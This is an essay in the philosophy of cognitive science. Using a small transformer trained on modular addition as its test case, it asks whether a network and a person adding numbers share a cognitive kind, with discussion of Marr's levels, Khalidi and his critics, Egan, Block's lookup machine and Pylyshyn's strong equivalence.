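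The network and the pupil still have different histories, since the pupil had a teacher and already knew ordinary arithmetic. Khalidi's reply to Ward suggests he might say that they share a kind for some purposes but not when classified by history. He wrote that we can group the wings of birds and aeroplanes together for some purposes and separate them when we ask how birds' wings evolved. He added that researchers on cognition often choose to classify by history.

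It is also doubtful that the network is cognitive. Khalidi says in *Cognitive Ontology* that cognitive science in the narrow sense explains the behaviour of creatures that have evolved to process information flexibly in order to manipulate their natural and social surroundings. Read literally, this excludes every AI system. Even without the requirement of evolution, a network that answers one type of question in one format would not qualify.

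### Three kinds of "concept"

Khalidi accepts that minds differ at the lower levels, but he assigns those differences to other kinds. For example, he argues that three of the proposed theories of what a concept is do not compete, because they belong to different levels.

| Theory | What it takes concepts to involve | Typical evidence | Level, according to Khalidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory theory | A place in a body of explanatory beliefs | Considered judgements and the reasons people give for them | Computational |
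| Prototype theory | A list of weighted typical features, which activates the concept when enough of them are present | Quick judgements about words or pictures | Algorithmic |
| Modal theory | Renewed activity in the brain's sensory, motor and emotional systems | Brain scans, along with reaction times | Implementation |

Khalidi splits the single kind "concept" into at least three, which he calls concept1, concept2 and concept3. The idea of being alive illustrates the difference between the first two. According to research he cites, children in North America typically acquire the concept at about age ten to twelve, and some six-year-olds can learn it with training. But children and adults also react immediately to things that seem to move by themselves, including a branch shaking in the wind. This reaction is not a judgement that the branch is alive, and people often suppress it a moment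 later. Khalidi concludes that the quick reaction and the considered concept are different kinds of thing, although one may influence the other.

McCaffrey, in *Concepts*, questions this use of Marr's levels to separate kinds. He thinks a successful theory of concepts could be described at every level. For example, activity in the brain's motor areas could amount to understanding the verb "kick" only if it had the right computational properties, such as occurring in response to a kicking horse as well as a kicking person. Khalidi replies that only concepts proper are cognitive kinds, and that their algorithmic and implementational counterparts are kinds in other domains.

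Adding might divide in the same way. The network and the pupil could share adding as a computational kind even if their methods of adding belong to different algorithmic kinds. Khalidi would call only the computational kind cognitive, but Weiskopf disputes that restriction.

### Weiskopf's objections

Marr's levels are kinds of question, and we can ask all three about a cash register without supposing that it contains three separate domains of things. Cognition, however, is part of the world, so Weiskopf argues in *Computation as the Boundary of the Cognitive* that identifying it with one of the levels is close to a category error. Khalidi infers such an identification from the success of computational explanations, but Weiskopf finds this inference too hasty for such a far-reaching conclusion.

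The inference has a gap. A computational explanation may succeed because the pattern it describes would hold whatever the algorithm, or only because the investigator's question doesn't concern the algorithm. Marr and Poggio's theory of what depth vision computes outlasted their first algorithm for it, so we can study what a system computes separately from how it computes it. But the first algorithm and its successor predicted different behaviour, which is how experiments could distinguish them. This gap weakens the argument that sameness at the computational level is enough, without showing that the conclusion is false. Khalidi would need evidence, case by case, that the causal pattern survives a change of algorithm.

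Weiskopf also denies that an appeal to function favours the computational level, because algorithms are defined by function too. Carrying, for instance, means moving a surplus to the next column, whether it is done with a pencil or a notched wheel. Even descriptions of the brain vary in how much physical structure they specify. If cognition belongs to only one level, which Weiskopf does not assume, there is at least as much reason to place it at the algorithmic level as at the computational one.

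Figdor (2023) makes a related criticism in *Muhammad Ali Khalidi's Cognitive Ontology*, a review of Khalidi's book, objecting that he gives no principled limits on which causal networks count as kinds. The steps of column addition form such a network. A carry changes the digit in the next column, and extra carries give a person more to remember and more chances to make a mistake. Column addition is therefore a good candidate for a kind on Khalidi's own account, and it is hard to see why that kind would not be cognitive. This undermines restricting cognitive kinds to the computational level, but it doesn't rule out a broader cognitive kind at that level, which might include both the AI network and the pupil.

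The most awkward objection is that if cognition is computation in Marr's sense, there are no cognitive processes. In Marr's theory of depth vision, the inputs are simplified images from the two eyes and the output is the distance to a surface. The theory explains that this distance can be computed by finding matching points in the two images and measuring the angle between them. It doesn't describe any process that does this, which belongs to the algorithmic level. Weiskopf finds the same separation between computation and process in Bayesian models of thought, which describe how an ideal reasoner would update probabilities. Many algorithms could approximate that reasoning, and they would fail in different ways.

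For arithmetic, this would mean that carrying, borrowing and recalling that 5 + 7 is 12 all fall outside cognition, as does the effect of worry on problems that require borrowing. Psychologists who study how people calculate would mostly not be studying cognition. Khalidi does allow for some processes, since a leopard causing an alarm call is a causal process even if nobody has specified the steps. But *Cognitive Kinds* lists learning and memory retrieval among cognitive processes, and much of what psychologists want to know about these is what happens between the input and the output. The objection therefore defeats the identification of cognition with Marr's computational level. Khalidi could still make the weaker claim that carrying and retrieval are cognitive processes, but that the function they serve decides which capacity they belong to. That would be enough to support the view that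 sameness at the computational level is sufficient.

### How people learn categories

Weiskopf uses research on category learning to illustrate how closely the levels depend on each other. A learner can store a prototype, which summarises what members of a category are usually like, or store individual examples, called exemplars, and compare new things with them. Suppose most members of a category look alike, but one looks as if it belongs elsewhere. A learner who relies on a single prototype will tend to put the odd member in the wrong category, while a learner who remembers it individually can classify it correctly. Smith and Minda (1998) found that people may begin with prototypes and later shift to memorised exemplars.

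Griffiths and colleagues (2007, 2008) built a computational model of why such a shift makes sense. The model groups objects into clusters by their features and builds categories out of the clusters. One parameter, α, controls how many clusters each category has, and another, γ, controls how much the categories share them. With α at 0 and γ at infinity, each category has one cluster of its own, as in prototype theory. With both at infinity, every object has its own cluster, as in exemplar theory. Other settings let the model add a cluster when the data warrant it, without sharing clusters between categories. With these settings, when all the items but one fit the prototype, the model switches strategy midway, as Smith and Minda's participants did, and does better than it would with either strategy alone.

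The model explains why switching is a rational response to the task, but it leaves open the algorithmic questions of what form people's representations take and what steps people take to change them. Griffiths and colleagues also started from algorithmic findings, because they wanted to explain evidence about prototypes and exemplars. Weiskopf concludes that research at the two levels is too closely connected to concern separate domains.

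The example is a weaker objection to Khalidi's division of concepts than Weiskopf suggests. Prototypes and exemplars are both forms of representation, so Khalidi could treat them as rivals within the algorithmic level. He denies only that prototype theory and theory theory are rivals. The example even slightly supports his view, because one computational account covers the same learner before and after a change of algorithm. But it also shows that one can't study the computational level and ignore the algorithms. Knowing whether a particular learner is relying on a prototype or on a memory of the item helps predict how that learner will classify the exception next time.

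Weiskopf has better arguments against the division itself. He points out that theory theory does not specify any function from inputs to outputs, so it is not a computational account in Marr's sense. Modal theory is not just about implementation either, since its supporters often take no brain measurements. In one experiment, they timed people's answers to questions such as whether a gorilla has a face, to learn about the form of the representations. Like McCaffrey's objection, these points suggest that a good theory of concepts would cover all three levels, and they make Khalidi's separate kinds look artificial. They don't refute the claim that sameness at the computational level is enough, because that level alone could still determine a capacity's identity even if people describe the capacity at all three.

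Weiskopf's earlier work also suggests a compromise. As Khalidi notes, Weiskopf argued in 2009 that the different kinds of concept all belong to one broader kind. Khalidi disagrees, but the idea would fit adding quite well. The network and the pupil would both belong to the broad kind but to different narrower kinds within it, as lions and tigers are both cats but different species.

### Drayson's objections and Khalidi's replies

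In *Marr's Levels and Ontology*, Drayson points out that researchers dispute Marr's levels even as a method. Some doubt that the levels are useful, and others reject the idea of starting from the computational level. Researchers can also accept the method without accepting that it reveals what exists. Many Bayesian modellers, for example, regard their computational descriptions as useful idealisations rather than literal accounts of the mind.

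Drayson also quotes the philosopher David Danks, who holds that the computational specification of a theory "significantly underdetermines" the theory's commitments. For example, someone who says that a pupil adds modulo 113 might mean only that the pupil's answers fit the function. They might also mean that the pupil represents both numbers and works out the result, or even that the pupil always reaches the ordinary total, 126, before subtracting. These three theories have the same computational specification but differ about what is in the pupil's head.

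This is Drayson's most important point for whether sameness at the computational level is enough. Khalidi's kinds require shared causes, and a specification doesn't guarantee a shared cause if it leaves open whether the pupil represents the numbers at all. A lookup table containing all 12,769 answers would also fit that specification.

Khalidi replied to two of Drayson's other points but not to the one about underdetermination. Drayson had cited Frances Egan's view that the computational level is purely mathematical, and Khalidi answered that history and surroundings give computational states a definite content. He could extend this answer to underdetermination by including the "why" in the specification. That would exclude some systems that just happen to give the right answers, but it would not determine whether a pupil reaches 126 as an intermediate step.

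Drayson also found it hard to reconcile Khalidi's separation of cognition from perception with Marr's work on vision. Drayson thought most of Khalidi's examples were forms of general-purpose thinking, which is especially hard to specify as a precise function. Khalidi denied that all his examples were of this type. But he agreed that he should have made clear that cognition is not the only domain at the computational level, and that the book should have said what cognition is in general. He now characterises cognition by flexibility in processing information, solving problems, performing tasks and manipulating the surroundings.

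Given this concession, a match on one function is not sufficient for sharing a cognitive kind. When a shop assistant adds up a bill mentally and a till adds up the same bill, they compute the same function for the same reason, so they match at the computational level in both of Marr's respects. But the till does nothing flexibly, and by Khalidi's own description it lies outside the cognitive domain. Khalidi could answer that we can also describe flexibility at the computational level, by looking at everything a system can do. The criterion would then require a match across a wide range of abilities, and the adding network has only one.

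Khalidi replied to Weiskopf and two other critics in *Kinds in the cognitive sciences* (2023), where he again supports his choice of the computational level by marking out the domain of cognition. He also describes the cognitive sciences as constraining one another. If those constraints include findings about algorithms, he can accept much of what Weiskopf says about category learning, because such findings could count for or against a computational theory without helping to determine which kind a capacity belongs to.

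### What one can infer from a shared function

For sameness at the computational level to be enough, it must also let us project findings from one member of the kind to another. If the network and a pupil both add modulo 113, then for both, the order of the numbers makes no difference and adding zero changes nothing. But these facts follow from the definition of modular addition, so we can know they hold for the network without studying pupils.

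The vervets do better on this test. The function of their calls, together with their surroundings, supports predictions about which mistakes will be common and which predators will have a call. Those predictions depend on the "why" as much as on the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the network and a person can differ in the "why". Someone using modular addition to tell the time has reason to guard more carefully against large errors, because being six hours out usually matters more than being one hour out. The network's training did not penalise large errors more than small ones, because the loss depended only on the probability the network gave to the right answer.

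## Do the network and the person compute the same thing?

A common summary of the test case is that the network and a person compute the same function by different algorithms. The difference in algorithm is well documented. The network combines sines and cosines, while a person carries digits. Whether the function is the same depends on which inputs one counts, what they stand for, and how much of Marr's "why" belongs in the description.

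### The range of inputs

The domain of the network's function, meaning the set of inputs for which it has a value, is the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network gives the answer a person should get on nearly all of these pairs, so the two are input-output equivalent on this domain, apart from the person's slips.

Someone who knows modular addition can also handle larger numbers and other moduli. To work out 168 + 71 modulo 113, they can subtract 113 from 168 to get 55, then add 71 and get 13 again. For 55 + 71 modulo 100, they subtract 100 instead of 113 and get 26. The network has no input for 168 or for the modulus. An engineer could add a symbol for 168, but the symbol's weights would start out random, so the answers would be arbitrary until someone retrained the network or copied the weights for 55. A new modulus would be a bigger change. The network's angles go round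 the circle in 113 steps, so nearly every number would need new angles.

Strictly, then, the network's function is a restriction of the person's, with the same values on a smaller domain. Different functions can share a restriction. For example, modular and ordinary addition give the same answers for the 6,441 of the network's pairs whose ordinary sum is below 113. Someone who tested only those pairs could not tell which of the two a system computes.

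People have limits too, since nobody can add numbers with a trillion digits. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, notes that addition has an infinite domain, so describing any physical device as computing it involves some idealisation. The idealisation seems better justified for the person than for the network. The person runs out of time, memory or paper, and with more of these the same steps would keep working. More time would not help the network add a number it has no symbol for.

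But this reason concerns the method, which belongs to the algorithmic level. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar case. A child looks at two shapes and two faces and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" if only one pair matches. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails with arrows probably never had the general ability. So what a system would do with untried inputs depends partly on how it handles the inputs already tried. To that extent, we can't settle what it computes before considering its algorithm.

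### Numbers or labels

Even on the shared range, the network's function may not be about numbers. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post about Marr, points out that one can describe an adding machine's inputs and outputs as numerals or as the numbers they denote, and that Marr switched between the two. Switching does little harm with a cash register, because everyone agrees on what its numerals mean. But the network's inputs are only labels, and reading them as different numbers can change which function it computes.

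Multiplication modulo 5 is a small example. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all powers of 2 modulo 5: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2², and 3 is 2³, because 8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents, and the exponents wrap round at 4 because 2⁴ is 16, which is 1 modulo 5. So 4 × 3 = 2 (modulo 5) becomes 2 + 3 = 1 (modulo 4). The table gives every product, with exponents in brackets.

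| × | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (0)** | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
| **2 (1)** | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (0) |
| **4 (2)** | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) |
| **3 (3)** | 3 (3) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) |

The numbers outside the brackets form the multiplication table modulo 5, and those inside form the addition table modulo 4. A device that took two inputs from a set of four arbitrary symbols and produced the correct symbol from the same set would fit both descriptions.

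This also happens in trained networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer of the same design as the adding network to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by which power of 3 each one is modulo 113, only four frequencies mattered, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. About 80% of the networks that Nguyen trained from other random starting weights worked the same way.

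Nguyen concludes that the network reduces multiplication to addition, but it has no separate step that converts each number to an exponent before adding. It looks up the sines and cosines for each label in a table of weights, just as the adding network does. If Nguyen had named the labels by their exponents, from 0 to 111, the same weights would belong to a network that adds modulo 112.

One can also describe the adding network as a multiplier. The powers of 4 modulo 227 repeat every 113 steps. If the label usually read as n stands for 4ⁿ modulo 227, then the network multiplies modulo 227, and 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 4 × 16 = 64. Even someone who insists that the network adds can choose what the labels mean. Doubling every number modulo 113 gives each label except 0 a new meaning but keeps every sum correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112 also works.

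This freedom has limits. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses a theorem about finite Abelian groups, which are the operations on a finite set that obey Marr's four rules for a shopping bill. The theorem states that any such operation is, under some labelling, modular addition or several modular additions carried out side by side. With 113 elements there can be only one, because 113 is prime. Taking the larger of two numbers breaks the rule about inverses, so no consistent relabelling turns it into addition. The network's behaviour therefore shows that its operation has the structure of addition modulo 113, but not that the labels stand for numbers.

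### Egan's mathematical functions

For Egan, that structure is nearly all a system needs to be an adder. A system computes addition, by this definition, if its physical states can be matched with numbers so that the states for n and m together cause the state for n + m. Adapted to modular addition, the definition makes the network an adder. But a similar matching exists for multiplication modulo 227, so the definition also makes the network a multiplier.

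This is awkward because *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, by Egan, also classifies computational mechanisms by the mathematical function they compute. Sorting networks this way requires knowing which function each one computes. Egan doubts that any causal or evolutionary relation ties a physical state to one particular mathematical object, so on this view causal and evolutionary facts can't settle which function a network computes.

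Egan thinks the choice of description is partly practical. A mathematical description is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind an ability, and there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors" (*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*). By this standard, addition modulo 113 seems to describe the adding network better than multiplication modulo 227 does, because the waves are regular when the labels are in the order 0 to 112. The same standard favours describing Nguyen's network as adding modulo 112, although Nguyen trained it on products.

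On this view, what a device is for does not affect which function it computes. To reach for a cup, the brain may subtract the position of the hand from the position of the cup. A sailor who knows the positions of the ship and some buried treasure relative to the home port can use the same subtraction to set a course. Egan regards talk of hands, cups and treasure as a "gloss" that connects the mathematical theory with the ability it is supposed to explain. If a person adds hours and the network adds labels, the two can still compute the same function, because the hours belong to the gloss.

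A reader of Egan's summary objected that theorists need the gloss from the start, because they decide what to look for by thinking about what the system does. Egan replied that a theory can begin with an ability described in terms of meaning without using those terms in its explanation. The work on multiplication gives both some support. Researchers who kept the numbers in their usual order missed the pattern, and Nguyen found it by thinking about the task. But once someone has found the waves, researchers can measure them without assuming anything about what the labels mean.

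### Fit with an environment

Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, argue that Egan captures Marr's "what" but neglects his "why". They illustrate the "why" with depth vision. If each eye's image contains four dots, a left dot can be paired with a right dot in 16 ways, but only four of these pairs are correct. In Marr and Poggio's theory, the visual system pairs each dot with at most one dot in the other image and favours pairings in which depth changes smoothly. These rules work because an object is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are fairly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same function would not find the correct pairs.

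Egan disagrees with Shagrir and Bechtel less than it seems. She also includes facts about the environment in the full theory of an ability, but she does not think they determine what kind of device something is. Shagrir and Bechtel are mainly concerned with explanation, so using their account to sort systems into kinds takes a further step. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) come closer to taking that step, because they hold that the environment helps determine which mathematical description is appropriate.

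They discuss a pocket calculator whose symbols nobody understands well. Its algorithm would be easier to work out if we knew that it was adding, but we would first have to discover that it was. As they interpret Marr, his solution was to look for clues in the surroundings. For example, one brain circuit receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and sends signals about where they should point. Position is the integral of velocity, so researchers inferred that the circuit performs integration.

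The adding network resembles that calculator, but its surroundings offer fewer clues. It deals only with training pairs and their answers, not with anything that comes in cycles of 113. Nanda and colleagues did not need the sums either, because they were studying how networks learn.

Suppose an engineer used the trained network to predict the position of a gear wheel with 113 teeth after it turns 55 teeth and then another 71. The labels would stand for positions of the wheel, and the order of the teeth would determine which number each label meant. Modular addition would be the right function for the job, so the network's computation would gain a "why" even though its weights had not changed. A person doing sums about the same wheel would be adding for the same reason.

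Shagrir and Bechtel also warn that not every regularity in a system is part of its task. Scientists spent about a hundred years trying to explain how animals produce heat, and largely stopped when they realised, around 1930, that the heat was a waste product. Nobody has a use for the adding network's conformity to multiplication modulo 227, which is a good reason not to call the network a multiplier. But as long as nobody uses its sums either, the case for calling it an adder rests mostly on convention and on how its makers produced the training data.

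Requiring a practical use for every sum would be too strict. The students in Beilock and DeCaro's experiments did modular arithmetic only because the experimenters asked them to, but they were still doing arithmetic. They also used the same numerals elsewhere to count things and pay for them, which the network does not do with its labels.

### What training can supply

A system's function may also come from its history, and on Garson's account training can arguably stand in for natural selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models. It adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, on which a behaviour succeeds if it produces the kind of outcome that helped establish that behaviour in the past.

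*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise compares training to artificial selection, with weights getting their function from helping to reduce the loss. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it less clear that training is the relevant kind of selection, but accepts that it resembles learning. On Shea's account, learning from feedback is enough. Training can then supply a standard of success, so a network that answers 14 for 55 + 71 has made a mistake and not merely done something different.

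Shea's account works fairly well for a frog that snaps at small dark things. Snapping helped frogs survive because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. It is harder for training to set a standard for adding. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that history can't separate two descriptions that always apply to the same things. Pellets separate the frog's two descriptions because they are small and dark but not nutritious, whereas nothing separates addition modulo 113 from multiplication modulo 227 over the network's labels. If Nanda and colleagues had produced their training set by multiplying, it could have contained the same combinations of labels, and with the same starting weights they would have got the same network.

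Training might still settle whether the network's function is to give the answer listed in the training data or the answer that fits the general rule. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails to name the capital but correctly predicts what people will write. The correct answer to a sum can't change like this, but training data can contain wrong answers. With moderate weight decay, the network of Wang and colleagues did not reproduce the wrong answers in its training set, although the loss penalised it for this.

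If that network's function was to give the listed answers, it was malfunctioning on the pairs whose listed answers were wrong, which seems odd to say of a network that had found the rule. We can avoid this conclusion by counting weight decay as part of the network's training history, since weight decay and the loss together determined which weights lasted. The network's function would then be to follow the general rule. This is a reasonable reading of its training, but it doesn't settle what the labels stand for.

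Besides getting feedback on sums, a pupil learns to count before learning to add, and uses numerals for prices, ages and distances. If every numeral meant twice its usual value modulo 113, the pupil's modular sums would still be correct, but a pupil who counted one apple would be saying there were two. Counting therefore settles which numeral means one, and the network's training included nothing like it. Researchers could train a network to count as well as add, so this is a limit of one training set, not of training in general.

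Sorting systems by history also has a drawback, which philosophers illustrate with "Swampman", an imaginary being that forms by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary person. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states would not immediately have settled content. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce the exact weights of the trained adding network. This copy would have no training history, so on a purely historical view it would at first have no function. Yet it would give the same answers as the original, and removing one of its frequencies would do the same damage.

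Almost everything researchers have learned about how the original works would therefore apply to the copy. Conclusions about training, such as the expectation that networks with a similar origin will also use waves, would not carry over. Classifying systems by their history makes sense for that kind of inference, but it is a poor test of whether two finished systems have the same ability.

### The resulting verdicts

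Whether the network and the person compute the same thing depends on which of these standards one applies.

| Standard | Do they compute the same thing? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers on the shared range | Yes, if the labels have their usual meanings | A different reading of the labels |
| Same function over the whole domain | No, because the network covers only part of the person's range | Comparing it with someone who can do only these sums |
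| Egan's mathematical function | Yes, for sums modulo 113 of numbers below 113 | A mathematical description that captures the network's workings better |
| Shagrir and Bechtel's "what" and "why" | The "what" matches, but the "why" generally does not | Using the network for a job that a person does with the same sums |
| History of learning | Only partly, since both learned from feedback but only the person learned to use numerals outside sums | Training the network to count as well |

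"Same function, different algorithm" is therefore accurate for answers to the 12,769 sums, with the labels read in the usual way. If the computational level includes the "why", the network and the person do not clearly match even on those sums. This limits the pair's use as evidence that two systems can match at the computational level and still differ in cognitive kind. Someone who thinks that a match at that level is enough for a shared kind can reply that this pair never fully matched, and that the network would have to cover a wider range, and do so for a person's reasons, to be a counterexample.

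## Must two systems use the same algorithm to share a kind?

The network and the person do not clearly match at the computational level, so comparing them can't show on its own whether a difference in algorithm matters. A better test would use two systems that behave identically and differ only in how they produce that behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a case, in which a machine converses as sensibly as a person but does so only by looking up its replies.

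### Block's lookup machine

Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, in words, to whatever anyone says. This view refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The machine works because people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block supposes that a large team lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth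 sentence of one of them. It therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type within the hour.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it doesn't show that he is good at chess.

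Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident rather than by copying, because it would still process information in the most elementary way. So his argument is about how a system works now, whatever its origin.

The case challenges the view that sameness at the computational level is enough to share a kind. A defender might answer that the machine and a person differ in Marr's "why", since the machine's only job is to sound sensible. But suppose an employer puts both to work answering enquiries at a railway station. Their answers are then the same and serve the same purpose, but it is still hard to believe that the machine thinks about trains.

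### Is the machine too big to matter?

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, the list would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. A definition of life that makes paper clips alive is a bad definition, whether or not paper clips exist. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine. The programmers could limit the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or arrange the replies as a branching tree to avoid storing the same opening many times. They could also aim to match ordinary people, who get bored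 and misread things, rather than produce perfect replies. But he concedes that these tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot. They point out that Turing may have claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that pass his test think, and a machine too large to exist can't refute that. McDermott does not see what difference this makes, but it matters for cognitive kinds, because a kind has to support projection among the systems that exist or that someone might build. If every feasible system that converses well also reasons, then we can soundly infer that a system reasons from its good conversation, even if a lookup machine is logically possible. Block's case is therefore stronger against a definition of intelligence than against a rule of inference.

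Another way to exclude the machine is to require that a system produce sensible replies without its resource needs growing exponentially. The philosopher Daniel Dennett favoured this. Block answers that adopting this requirement means conceding his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing.

McDermott's own objection is that the table might not be trivial. If cognitive science succeeds, someone could write a program that models a human mind, and an automatic procedure could then convert that program into a table, as programmers sometimes speed up software by calculating its answers in advance. Nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to this optimised version, so we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

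### A table that would fit

Anyone can build the complete lookup table for addition modulo 113. It holds 12,769 answers at seven bits each, or about 11 kilobytes, so the argument that a lookup table would be too large to fit in the universe doesn't apply to it. The table gives the same answer as the trained network on every sum the network gets right.

The intuition that lookup is unintelligent is weaker here than in Block's case. People add partly by lookup, since skilled adults usually recall that 5 + 7 is 12. Somebody who had memorised all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would be extending what these adults do with single digits. It is not absurd to say that this person can add modulo 113, though we might say that they know the sums and can't work them out.

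The table and the network still differ in how changes and missing information affect them. Changing one entry in the table spoils one sum, whereas changing the angles the network uses for 55 affects all 225 sums that include 55, and removing one of its five frequencies affects every sum. A table with entries for only the 30% of pairs in the network's training set cannot answer the rest, while the network gets nearly all of them right. During the memorisation phase of its training, the network was in a position similar to the table's.

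We can also test McDermott's argument on the small table. Suppose an engineer runs the trained network on every pair and records the answers. The resulting table is an optimised version of the network in McDermott's sense, and no human worked out any of the sums in it. But it contains nothing that corresponds to an angle, because the engineer kept the network's answers and removed the intermediate states that produced them. Block and his opponents disagree about whether a mental state could survive the removal of those intermediate states, so McDermott's principle can't settle the matter without further argument. He has shown that a table's answers need not come from its programmers' intelligence, but Block's remark about a cosmic accident already allowed for that.

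Even if Block is right that processing matters, it doesn't follow that two intelligent systems must process information in the same way. Block describes Martians who are indistinguishable from us in behaviour but have very different psychological mechanisms. For example, one species might reason directly in sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says that denying the Martians are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His view rules out certain kinds of processing as the source of intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't require any particular algorithm.

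### Pylyshyn's stricter standard

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a computer program explains how people do a task only if it is strongly equivalent to them, meaning that it uses the same algorithm, made up of the same basic operations. Input-output equivalence is not enough. He set this requirement for models of human thought, not for intelligence as such.

Pylyshyn's reason for caring about algorithms resembles Khalidi's reason for caring about kinds. Kersten, West and Brook explain in *Leveling the Field* that Marr's levels are for asking different questions, while Pylyshyn's are for capturing different generalisations. If some regularities can be stated only in a particular vocabulary, that is a reason to recognise a separate level. For instance, someone may do badly on a memory task because their memory store is small, and this explanation applies equally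 whether they were trying to remember a list of names or the digits of a sum. If a cognitive kind should support regularities like this, it has to include facts about storage and steps.

The requirement about basic operations exists because an algorithm is only as definite as its smallest steps. Two devices can both follow the instruction "multiply 7 by 8" even if one has a circuit that multiplies in a single step and the other can only add, so it adds up eight sevens. But the device that adds takes longer and has more chances to go wrong as the second number grows.

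Pylyshyn proposed two main kinds of evidence for strong equivalence.

1. Time and errors. If two systems take the same steps, the problems that need more steps in one should need more in the other. They should therefore be slow on the same problems and tend to make similar mistakes.
2. Resistance to beliefs and goals. A basic operation should work the same way whatever the person believes or wants. Suppose a pupil who hears that a rough answer will do starts rounding numbers before adding them. Adding two-digit numbers is then not a basic operation for that pupil, because knowledge of the task has changed how they do it.

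The adding network and the person do not match when we compare how long they take on different sums. The network handles every sum in a single pass with the same number of steps. People are slower and less accurate on sums with larger numbers (the problem-size effect), partly because they rely less on recall for these.

A system could take the same time on every problem and still make more errors on some than on others, so errors need a separate check. In the idealised trigonometric algorithm, each candidate's score depends only on its distance from the right answer, so the right answer outscores the next-best candidate by the same margin in every sum. A trained network only approximates this algorithm, so its margins vary somewhat, but the algorithm gives no reason to expect them to shrink as the numbers get larger.

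The basic operations differ too. The network multiplies values by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple units, whereas an adult's basic operations include recalling that 5 + 7 is 12. An adult can also switch methods after hearing that speed matters more than accuracy. The trained network can't switch, and its input has no place for that information.

So the network is not strongly equivalent to a person. But people can also fail to be strongly equivalent to one another. Beilock and DeCaro's students, for example, used different methods. Even one adult might recall the answer to 2 + 3 but count up to find 8 + 7. If sharing a capacity required strong equivalence, that adult would have used a different capacity for each sum. This result is acceptable if the aim is to model the steps in a particular calculation, as Pylyshyn's was, but poor if the aim is to find out who can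 add.

### What matching times can show

A network with a single fixed pass can't reproduce human response times, but a reasoning model might. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers, and the amount of text varies by problem. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the length of this text with the time people needed for the same problems.

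They counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they did not use the model's running time because it depends more on the hardware than on the work the model does. The published study covered seven tasks:

- arithmetic in numerals
- arithmetic in words
- syllogisms
- judgements of whether statements are consistent
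- relational reasoning, such as ordering items from a set of comparisons
- intuitive judgements about causes
- ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 produced correlated with human response times at an average of 0.57 within tasks and at 0.97 across tasks. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it compares seven averages and some of the tasks are plainly much longer than others. The within-task correlation is more informative about method, and it accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people take over different problems of the same type.

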